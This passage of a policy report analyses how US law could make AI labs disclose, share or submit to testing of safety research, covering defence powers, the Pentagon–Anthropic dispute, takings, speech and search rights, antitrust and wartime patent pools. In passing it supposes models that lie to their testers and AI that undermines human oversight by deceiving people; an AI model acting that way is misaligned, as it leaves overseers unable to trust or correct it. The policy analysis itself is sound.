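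If such a control returned, Commerce could attach conditions to each licence. A lab that wanted to run its best model in a data centre abroad might have to describe its security and let officials test the model first. The conditions would not bind a lab that kept the weights in the United States and away from foreign staff, because it would need no licence for them.

Export controls mostly restrict sharing rather than compel it. If Commerce listed the code for the lie detector, a lab could need a licence to give it privately to a rival whose engineers include foreign nationals. The controls generally don't cover published information, so a lab could avoid the problem by posting the method online. But that would make it available to every developer in the world, including those in China.

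### Patent secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret when publishing it as a patent would harm national security. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention without permission. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who violates the order faces up to two years in prison and loses the right to the patent. Inventors who comply can claim compensation.

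This lets officials see the invention, but the order then forbids the sharing that safety researchers want. The act also depends on someone applying for a patent, so it doesn't cover a lab that keeps its detector as a trade secret.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can also make testing a condition of buying a model, which needs no separate statute because the lab agrees to it in the contract. Contracts can also lead to some sharing of research. Under the Pentagon's standard terms, when public and private money jointly fund technical work, the government normally gets the right to share the resulting data with other contractors for government purposes. It gets much narrower rights in work that a company funded itself, as frontier labs do with most of their safety research.

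A dispute with Anthropic has shown how hard the government can press a supplier that refuses its terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

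In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms for supplying Claude. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems, and also to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

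Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, but law professor Alan Rozenshtein analyzed it in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), published in Lawfare. He distinguished two possible demands. The Pentagon could demand the existing model without the contractual limits on its use and argue that it was ordering a normal product on different terms. An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to justify under Title I, because the Pentagon would be ordering a product that Anthropic did not make. An order to develop a lie detector for the government, or to adapt one for a rival's model, would have the same weakness.

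Anthropic held to its position. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. The courts reached opposite results:

- In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

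The difference between the statutes may matter to other labs, because the one at issue in Washington applies more easily to an American company. It covers sabotage by "any person", while the one at issue in California refers to sabotage by "an adversary". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

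The Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions on its own use of a model, so the case did not test whether it could demand safety research or access for evaluators. The same reasoning could still support such a demand. Every lab that updates its models can influence them, and if that ability counts as a risk, the Pentagon could tell a lab that only thorough government testing will remove the risk. The California ruling suggests a limit, because officials may not use a designation to punish a company for its views. A testing clause that applied to every bidder would be much easier to defend than a designation aimed at one company during a public dispute.

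Even pressure this harsh may fail, since Anthropic preferred to lose the business and go to court.

### What would need a new statute

| Power | Disclosure | Sharing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | Poor fit | Only on a strained reading | Models already on sale |
| DPA section 705 | Yes | Only if the president releases confidential answers | Perhaps inspection of the lab's own tests |
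| DPA section 708 | If labs agree | If labs agree | If labs agree |
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings with a foreign interest | No | No |
| Export controls | From licence applicants | No, and they can obstruct it | As a condition of a licence |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications only | No, and it can forbid it | No |
| Procurement | From suppliers | Mainly research with public funding | From suppliers |

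Disclosure is the only duty a president could impose on every frontier lab without a new statute, provided that Congress keeps section 705 of the Defense Production Act in force. The government has imposed it once, for about a year. A president can also revoke such a duty alone, which is how that one ended.

Under existing law, officials could use priority orders to test models that are on sale and contracts to test models from willing suppliers, but they have no clear power to test a model that a lab uses only internally. The June 2026 executive order doesn't close this gap, because its reviews of new models are voluntary.

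A general duty to share safety research would need an act of Congress. The president could try to create one by collecting research under section 705 and then declaring that national defence required its release. But each release would probably prompt a lawsuit, and labs that expected their research to be released would have good reason to write less down.

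## What limits do property, speech and search rights set?

Congress could require labs to share safety research, but the US Constitution would limit how the law worked. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use (a "taking"). The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak, and the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches. None of them rules out compulsory sharing. Property rights would mostly make it expensive, and search rights would give the lab a chance to object before it complied. The effect of speech rights is harder to predict.

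Suppose a lab has an unpublished training method that reduces deception in its models. A new statute requires the lab to give the method to a federal institute, which passes it to four rivals. No court has ruled on a law like this, but one has ruled on a fairly similar law about pesticides.

### One company's safety data, another company's product

A company must register a pesticide with the federal government before selling it in the United States, and must support its application with test data. The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use one company's data to assess a competitor's application, so that the competitor didn't have to repeat the tests. The EPA could also release much of the data to the public. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, sued over the law.

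In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats it as property. Whether the EPA had taken that property depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Congress had rewritten the pesticide law twice, so the answer varied by submission date.

| Date of submission | Terms at the time | Result |
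|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA promised not to disclose trade secrets, or use them for a rival without consent | A taking, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could use the data for rivals after a period of exclusive use, and could release most safety data | No taking |

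In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984), the Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning one that a sensible company could rely on when spending its money. An explicit promise created that expectation. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA might use or release its data but submitted the data anyway to get its products registered. For the years before 1972, Monsanto could point only to a general law that punishes officials who leak trade secrets without authority, which the majority did not consider a promise. Justice O'Connor dissented on the pre-1972 data.

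The 1978 law also set up a payment system. A company had exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient for ten years. After that, a rival could rely on the data if it offered to pay. Rivals could use other data on the same terms without waiting. The duty to pay ended 15 years after the data was first submitted. If the companies could not agree on a price within 90 days, either could start binding arbitration, and a data owner that refused to take part lost its right to payment. The European Union has a comparable system for chemicals.

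Monsanto also argued that the law served its competitors rather than the public. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress could reasonably want to avoid duplicate research and help new companies enter the market. Monsanto also could not stop the EPA from using its data and could only sue the government for compensation afterwards. These points would make it hard for the lab to block the sharing statute on property grounds, even though four rivals would benefit most directly.

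But the sharing statute would take more from the lab than the pesticide law took from Monsanto. The U.S. Department of Justice (1984) told the Court that the pesticide law left formulas and manufacturing processes protected as trade secrets, though the 1978 law made an exception that let the EPA disclose process details when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. A training method resembles a manufacturing process more than a test result. The EPA could also rely on Monsanto's data without showing them to a rival, but a rival lab would have to see a training method to use it. A duty to share test results would therefore be closer to the precedent than a duty to share methods.

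### When permission to sell is the only reward

Massachusetts tested the limits of *Monsanto* with a 1996 law that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the additives in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish the list if this "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes and feared that the lists would help competitors copy them.

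The First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) upheld an order blocking the Massachusetts law. Judge Juan Torruella weighed the companies' expectations, the economic damage and the nature of the government's action. The law would have destroyed the companies' trade secrets entirely, yet the state had to show only that publication "could" help. Massachusetts argued that the companies could choose to stop selling there. Torruella answered that Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use, while the tobacco companies would get only permission to sell a lawful product. He also noted that the companies had never challenged a Texas law that required similar lists but kept trade secrets confidential.

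*Reilly* is a weaker precedent than *Monsanto*. It binds only federal courts in New England and Puerto Rico, and its three judges split three ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) noted. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but thought the companies' expectation of secrecy was enough to decide the case. The companies won an injunction instead of money partly because Massachusetts did not argue on appeal that an injunction was the wrong remedy.

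Torruella's main distinction gained support in 2015 with the Supreme Court's decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The government had made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, and defended this as a condition of selling raisins. The Court ruled that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can trade for property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. In a dispute over the sharing statute, the lab would compare its models to raisins, while the government would compare them to the pesticides in *Monsanto*. The government's comparison would be stronger if the method reduced a serious danger.

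xAI has already brought a property claim of this kind, arguing that California's AB 2013 took its trade secrets by requiring developers to publish "high-level" summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge found the property claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had presented it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. A lab ordered to hand over one particular method would not have that difficulty.

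### Access to the building

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) is about physical access. A California regulation let union organisers onto farms for one hour before work, one at lunch and one after work, on up to 120 days a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court undercuts California farm labor organizers* (2021). The Supreme Court held six to three that this was a taking. It did not weigh the damage to the farms or the state's reasons, because the regulation gave outsiders a right to enter private property.

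Government testers entering a lab would probably be in a stronger position. The law firm Snell & Wilmer lists three exceptions to the rule: isolated intrusions, access that property law has long allowed, and access that an owner grants in return for a benefit. According to Lewis & Clark Law School, the majority put most health and safety inspections in the last group, because owners accept them in return for a permit, licence or registration. Justice Stephen Breyer worried in dissent that the ruling still threatened many inspection laws.

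Frontier labs have no federal licence, so the benefit exception does not clearly apply to them. A statute that created one could make access for testers a condition of the licence. Even evaluators who work inside the lab all year would then have a good legal basis for access, because they would be checking for a public danger. Engineers from a rival lab would be much more like the union organisers.

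### Facts, opinions and compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech. Such laws can face three very different tests, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

- **Zauderer.** The government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial public interest and are not unduly burdensome. The test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Most disclosure laws pass.
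- **Central Hudson.** This applies to commercial speech, roughly speech connected with a sale. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- **Strict scrutiny.** This is the usual test for other laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must have a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.

Until 2018, courts usually applied *Zauderer* to factual disclosures by businesses. That year, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made licensed centres opposed to abortion post a notice telling women that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that abortion was plainly controversial and that the notice described services the centres did not provide.

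Lower courts have since treated scientific disputes as controversies too. They have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a law requiring labs to warn of one would be vulnerable.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The court applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that the state could make companies disclose their existing moderation policies. In another case, it blocked a law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children, because the law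 made businesses "opine on" harmful content.

California's SB 53 has a similar weakness because the risk assessments it requires labs to publish are partly opinions, though about their own models rather than other people's speech. A lie detector's error rates are facts, so a law that required labs to disclose only those would be easier to defend.

xAI's lawsuit, *X.AI v. Bonta*, tested some of these rules on California's AI disclosure law. Judge Jesus Bernal treated the training-data summaries it requires as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the government to meet, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Bernal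 ruled for California at this stage but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California defended the law in July 2026, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

Bernal's reasoning would not help the government defend the sharing statute, because customers learn nothing when a federal institute privately sends a training method to four companies. The government would instead have to argue that it wants a working technique and is not making the lab express anything. That argument would probably succeed for existing code and records, since companies routinely give regulators confidential documents. It would be weaker if the statute made researchers write new assessments of how dangerous their model was.

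### The right to object first

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. Officials normally need a warrant to inspect the private parts of a business without its consent. For a safety inspection, a judge can issue one even if officials don't suspect a crime, as long as the inspection follows reasonable general rules, such as a regular schedule. The test for document demands is less strict. The agency must have the authority to ask, and its request must be relevant and reasonably specific.

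In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to show police their guest records on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court ruled five to four that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they can be punished for refusing it.

The city could easily fix this by having police issue a subpoena, with a hearing only if the owner objected. If officers feared that the owner would alter the records before the hearing, they could guard the records until then. An AI statute could likewise let officials order a lab to preserve its code and test results until a judge ruled.

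Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. The Court in *Patel* counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, even though the city licensed them. The government could argue that frontier models are more dangerous than hotels, but federal regulation of labs is too new to make the exception a reliable basis for a statute. Letting labs object before an inspection would delay officials somewhat, but they can act without a warrant in an emergency.

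### Four versions of the sharing statute

Whether the statute would survive a legal challenge depends on its terms. These are the most likely results, assuming the lab can object to a neutral decision-maker before it faces any penalty.

| Version | Property | Speech | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab must hand over the method, and four rivals get it | Probably a taking, so the government owes money | The lab has a claim but would probably lose | Lawful |
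| The duty is a condition of a future licence | Probably no taking if the licence is a real benefit | Little change | Lawful, and inspections are easier to justify |
| The lab receives compensation | No claim if the payment is adequate | No change | No change |
| The institute keeps the method | Probably no taking | The lab's claim is weaker | No change |

In the basic version, the lab developed its method as a trade secret, and the government offers nothing in return. Even if all four rivals promised to tell nobody else, the lab would lose its advantage over its most important competitors. It could still use the method itself, but the Court in *Monsanto* considered that irrelevant, because a trade secret gets its value from competitors not having it. The lab would probably have to hand over the method and then sue for its value.

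The payment might be smaller than the lab expects, because compensation covers the owner's loss. In the earlier example with invented figures, the lab that discovered the method lost 8 in sales by sharing it. It would be due 8, rather than the 24 its four rivals gained or the 10 it spent on development. Each rival could pay 2 and still gain 4. With a real method, the lab and its rivals would dispute the size of the loss, since unpublished training methods have no market price.

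The licence version follows the post-1978 pesticide rules. The lab would know the terms before it applied, and the duty would have to be rationally related to a legitimate public purpose. To avoid the objection in *Reilly*, the licence should offer more than permission to stay in business, for example a period of exclusive use before rivals receive the method.

The lab would still have two arguments. First, a lab that needed a licence even to train a model would have much less choice than Monsanto, which could refuse to register a pesticide in the United States and sell it abroad. Second, the lab might have developed the method before the statute existed. The law firm Jones Walker makes this point about AB 2013, which covers systems that developers built without warning of the duty. On the second argument, *Monsanto* helps the government, because the Court looked at the terms when the company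 submitted its data, not when it paid for the research.

A licence would weaken the lab's speech rights less. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court warned that states cannot reduce those rights simply by requiring a licence.

If the institute keeps the method confidential, the lab still has its secret and largely loses its property claim, as the tobacco companies' acceptance of the Texas law suggests. The institute could use the method to judge whether rivals' models were safe enough, but the rivals could not use it to improve their models. If the government promised confidentiality and Congress decided two years later that the rivals needed the method, the lab could demand payment, as Monsanto could for the data it submitted between 1972 and 1978. To avoid that claim, Congress would have to state in the licence terms, before the lab submitted anything, that the method might be shared.

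## Does antitrust law stop labs from sharing safety work?

American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, lets labs share most safety research. It is much more likely to prohibit an agreement to delay a model's release, even for safety reasons. Labs' lawyers can't always predict how a court would treat a new kind of cooperation, and this uncertainty probably discourages some lawful sharing. In 2026 politicians, officials and the labs disagreed about whether Congress should pass an antitrust exemption, a law that shields specified cooperation between competitors from antitrust law.

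### How courts judge cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the ban to cover only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal automatically, or "per se". If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, the challenger does not have to prove harm, and the court will not consider justifications. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by slowing innovation. The companies can then point to benefits such as better products, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits. Companies usually win such cases, but only after long and expensive litigation.

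A court can fine a company up to $100 million and imprison an executive for up to ten years for an antitrust violation, although the Justice Department normally brings criminal charges only for per se violations. A customer or competitor who wins a private lawsuit receives three times its losses.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. A lab that publishes its lie detector on its own initiative has made no agreement, so it runs almost no antitrust risk. The same should be true of a lab that hands over a method because a statute requires it to. But the statute would not protect everything the labs' engineers said to each other at the handover. If they also coordinated launch dates, that could be an illegal agreement.

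Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence. The labs that signed the White House accord therefore cannot rely on the president's approval if they also agree to limit what they sell.

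### A test set, a method and a delay

If five labs exchanged the questions they use to try to get their models to lie, a court would apply the rule of reason and almost certainly allow it, because the questions contain no information about prices and better tests improve every lab's products. In 2000 the Justice Department reviewed a similar plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange information about weaknesses in their computer security. The department said it did not intend to challenge the plan, which kept prices out of the discussions. The labs would need similar limits, and should leave out details such as the planned release date of the model they tested.

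If the labs instead develop a better lie detector together and publish the method, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to judge their joint research under the rule of reason. If the labs also notify the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who sues over the research can recover only actual losses. A competitor that lost $10 million could then win $10 million instead of $30 million.

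The 1984 law generally does not cover an agreement that requires members to share inventions they made outside the venture. The five labs could rely on it to build a new detector together, but a deal to pool all their existing safety methods would mostly fall outside it. The pool might still be legal, but the labs would face the usual triple damages if they lost an antitrust suit.

An agreement to hold back new models for 90 days while the labs fix the models' lying is much riskier. Customers would have fewer products to choose from, so a court could see the agreement as a limit on output. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that such an agreement could be illegal per se, and that safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

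The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Labs would be making much the same argument if they blamed the race between them for unsafe models. They would do better to argue that a short joint pause to complete a specific test gives customers a product that works. Any lab can also pause on its own without breaking antitrust law, but it may lose customers to labs that don't pause.

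### What labs can do in advance

| Option | Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notification under the 1984 law | No triple damages | Covers the venture's own work, not a general exchange of research |
| Justice Department business review letter, or FTC advisory opinion | The agency says whether it expects to object | Does not bind private plaintiffs or states |
| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) | A defence in court against federal and state antitrust claims | Needs a presidential finding and close government supervision |

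To get a business review letter, companies describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. According to Just Security, the answer often takes months, which is too slow when a lab has just found a dangerous flaw that its competitors' models may share. But the agencies can work faster. During the pandemic in 2020, they promised to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

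A section 708 agreement offers the strongest protection of the three, but the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Companies that use the agreement as cover for breaking antitrust law lose the defence. Only a section 708 agreement could realistically protect a joint delay, and only if the government approved the delay as part of it.

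Some evidence suggests that antitrust worries limit cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Just Security quotes him as saying that the forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation by Chinese labs, and had not discussed how to counter it.

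A lab that doesn't want to share safety work has an incentive to cite antitrust risk, though, and Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also hinder cooperation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were working together on safety by September 2026 without an antitrust exemption.

### The Banks and Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption in July 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. Representative Bob Latta had drafted a very similar clause in June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On 23 July the sponsors introduced a stand-alone version, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect two activities:

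- exchanging information or assistance about a serious AI security risk;
- agreeing to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce such a risk, if the companies first send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

The risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, theft by a hostile state, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee or control it, including by deceiving them. A model that lied to its testers could therefore count as one of these risks if its lies made it much harder for the lab to oversee.

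The protection is an affirmative defence, so a lab that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Only an insubstantial part of its conduct could serve any other purpose. A lab that receives information must also have internal controls that limit other uses of it.

These conditions are easy to meet for a test set and much harder to meet for an alignment method that also makes models more capable. If the lie detector also helped labs train more accurate models, a plaintiff could argue that the labs had shared it to improve their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback might well have failed to meet the conditions for the same reason.

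The bill's safeguards are weaker for joint delays than for exchanges of information. It expressly denies protection to price-fixing, market division and boycotts only when they arise from such exchanges. For a joint delay, the main safeguards are the exclusive-purpose test and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction.

The stand-alone version also changed when that power applies. Under the July amendment, companies would lose their immunity if the attorney general determined that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts. Under the stand-alone bill, if the companies prove their good faith and purpose, the attorney general must show that their actions would probably increase the overall risk. Latta's version would have sent notices to the FTC as well, but both Senate versions leave the FTC out. The notices stay secret in all the versions, so customers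 might never learn why several labs had released nothing for months.

The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", its usual wording for setting an amendment aside until someone calls it up. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption did not survive the negotiations. The stand-alone bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Neither the amendment nor the bill had become law by early December 2026.

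### Who wants an exemption?

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed it, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The argument became more heated in September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for antitrust permission so that competing labs could coordinate to slow development, but OpenAI said it needed no exemption.

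FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The worry is that large labs would use both the exemption and the regulations to keep smaller competitors out.

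Some critics of big technology companies agree with the administration on this. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists about labs that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. One specialist pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

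A well-known example is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device helped draft a letter, sent in the name of a standards committee, that made a new competitor's device look unsafe. The leading maker's sales staff then used the letter to win customers. A committee of large labs that set a standard for lie detectors could do the same to a start-up.

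Supporters of legislation answer that guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. They point to cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the FTC declared in 2014 that antitrust should not prevent companies from exchanging information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption in 2015. The Banks and Schiff bill is modeled on that exemption. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Congress extended the 2015 law in February 2026 only until the end of September.

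Just Security's article also criticises the agencies for withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them. Its authors helped develop the bill, so they are not neutral, but some opponents of an exemption agree with their reading of the law on joint delays. One of the Chamber's specialists thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent a court from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

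Guidance is probably enough for test sets, incident reports and most joint research, since these are already likely to be legal and lawyers mainly need reassurance. It is not enough for joint delays, because the agencies can promise not to sue over a delay but can't change how a court would judge it.

### When car makers shared their research

*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* shows what can go wrong when competitors cooperate on safety. In the 1950s American car makers agreed to work together to reduce pollution from their cars and to share the resulting patents for free, which they presented as a public service. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest companies, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had used the arrangement since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls.

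According to the government, the car makers had agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others, and had tried several times to delay installation. In 1964, for example, they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although the government alleged that all of them could have done so a year earlier. California then approved devices from four outside companies, and this approval made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers soon found they could meet the earlier date with their own technology.

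The companies settled in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement, a consent decree, barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about those controls. It also required them to license the shared patents free to anyone who asked, and barred them from making joint statements to regulators about pollution standards unless the regulator authorised them.

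Labs could repeat this without any obvious bad intent. Suppose the five labs agree to adopt a shared lie detector in July, and one of them finds in January how to catch 97% of lies instead of 90%. If it waits until July so as not to embarrass the others, six months of users get a worse detector than they could have had. The 1969 case suggests several safeguards:

- Every lab stays free to do its own research and to adopt a better method as soon as it is ready.
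- Labs outside the group can use the results on fair terms.
- Each lab tells regulators separately what it can do and how soon.
- Government testers check those claims against work from outside the group, as the independent devices let California do.

The Banks and Schiff bill would not protect labs that agreed to hold back a better detector, because holding it back would not reduce the risk. But the bill does not require labs to share results with outsiders or to answer regulators separately. Congress could add both requirements. Copying the whole consent decree would be a mistake, because its ban on exchanging confidential information would stop labs from privately sharing methods too dangerous to publish.

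### The position in Europe

EU law similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition, under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It allows those that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The largest labs together would probably exceed that in some markets, and would then have to judge for themselves whether their agreement met Article 101's conditions. If they were wrong, each could be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

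The European Commission decided a similar case against car makers in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The Commission accepted some of the companies' technical cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid. By the same reasoning, labs in Europe could probably agree on a common format for their deception tests, but not on a limit to how good their lie detectors should be.

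## What happened when governments made rivals pool inventions?

American officials have forced or pressed rival companies to share inventions several times. Production usually rose, and later invention also rose in most of the cases economists have measured. The clearest exception is a pool of sewing machine patents that manufacturers set up themselves in 1856, which seems to have slowed innovation. But most of this evidence concerns patents, which anyone can read, and almost none concerns safety, so it supports compulsory sharing of AI safety research less than it first appears to.

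### The aircraft pool of 1917

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, two rival companies held the most important American aircraft patents. Wright-Martin owned the Wright brothers' patent on controlling a plane in flight, and Curtiss, the largest manufacturer, owned several others. Wright-Martin wanted a 5 percent royalty from every other manufacturer, and officials feared that lawsuits would delay military orders.

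In March 1917 Congress provided $1 million to buy the aircraft patents or to take them and compensate their owners. The government could also reward companies that cooperated. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed to a pool in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the pool, was formed on 24 July, and the pool soon included nearly 200 patents (*Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*).

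Members could use one another's patents and dropped all claims against each other for past infringement. For each plane, a member paid $200, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association. The payments to the two companies would stop once each had received $2 million. The government was buying nearly all the planes, so taxpayers bore most of the cost. The pool also covered members' later patents, though arbitrators could award extra money for an exceptionally valuable one.

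American factories built 411 aircraft in 1916, 2,148 in 1917 and 14,020 in 1918. The pool probably explains little of this growth. On the day the association was formed, President Wilson signed a law that provided $640 million for military aviation, and that much money would have increased production under almost any patent rules. Ron Katznelson and John Howells dispute that patents were holding the industry back. *Patent Wars Sidebar* summarises their argument that production and investment were already rising before 1917 and that a 5 percent royalty was normal business practice.

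The pool lasted more than half a century after the emergency ended. Congressional committees investigated it repeatedly, as SNAC's *Manufacturers Aircraft Association* notes, and the Justice Department brought an antitrust case that ended it in 1975.

### Rubber and penicillin

To make enough synthetic rubber, companies had to share know-how as well as patents. In early 1942, Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber supply. American companies could make synthetic rubber, but only in small amounts, and they used different methods.

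The government had started to arrange cooperation a few weeks earlier. On 19 December 1941 Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four big tyre makers, Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and United States Rubber, agreed to share patents and technical information through the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. In March 1942 Standard Oil also agreed to license its synthetic rubber patents free of charge for the rest of the war, as part of a settlement of antitrust charges over its dealings with the German chemical company IG Farben.

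That month the companies also agreed on a common recipe, roughly three parts butadiene to one part styrene, so an improvement at one plant could work at all the others. The government spent about $700 million on some 50 plants, paid the companies a fee to run them, and bought the rubber. Output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 800,000 in 1945.

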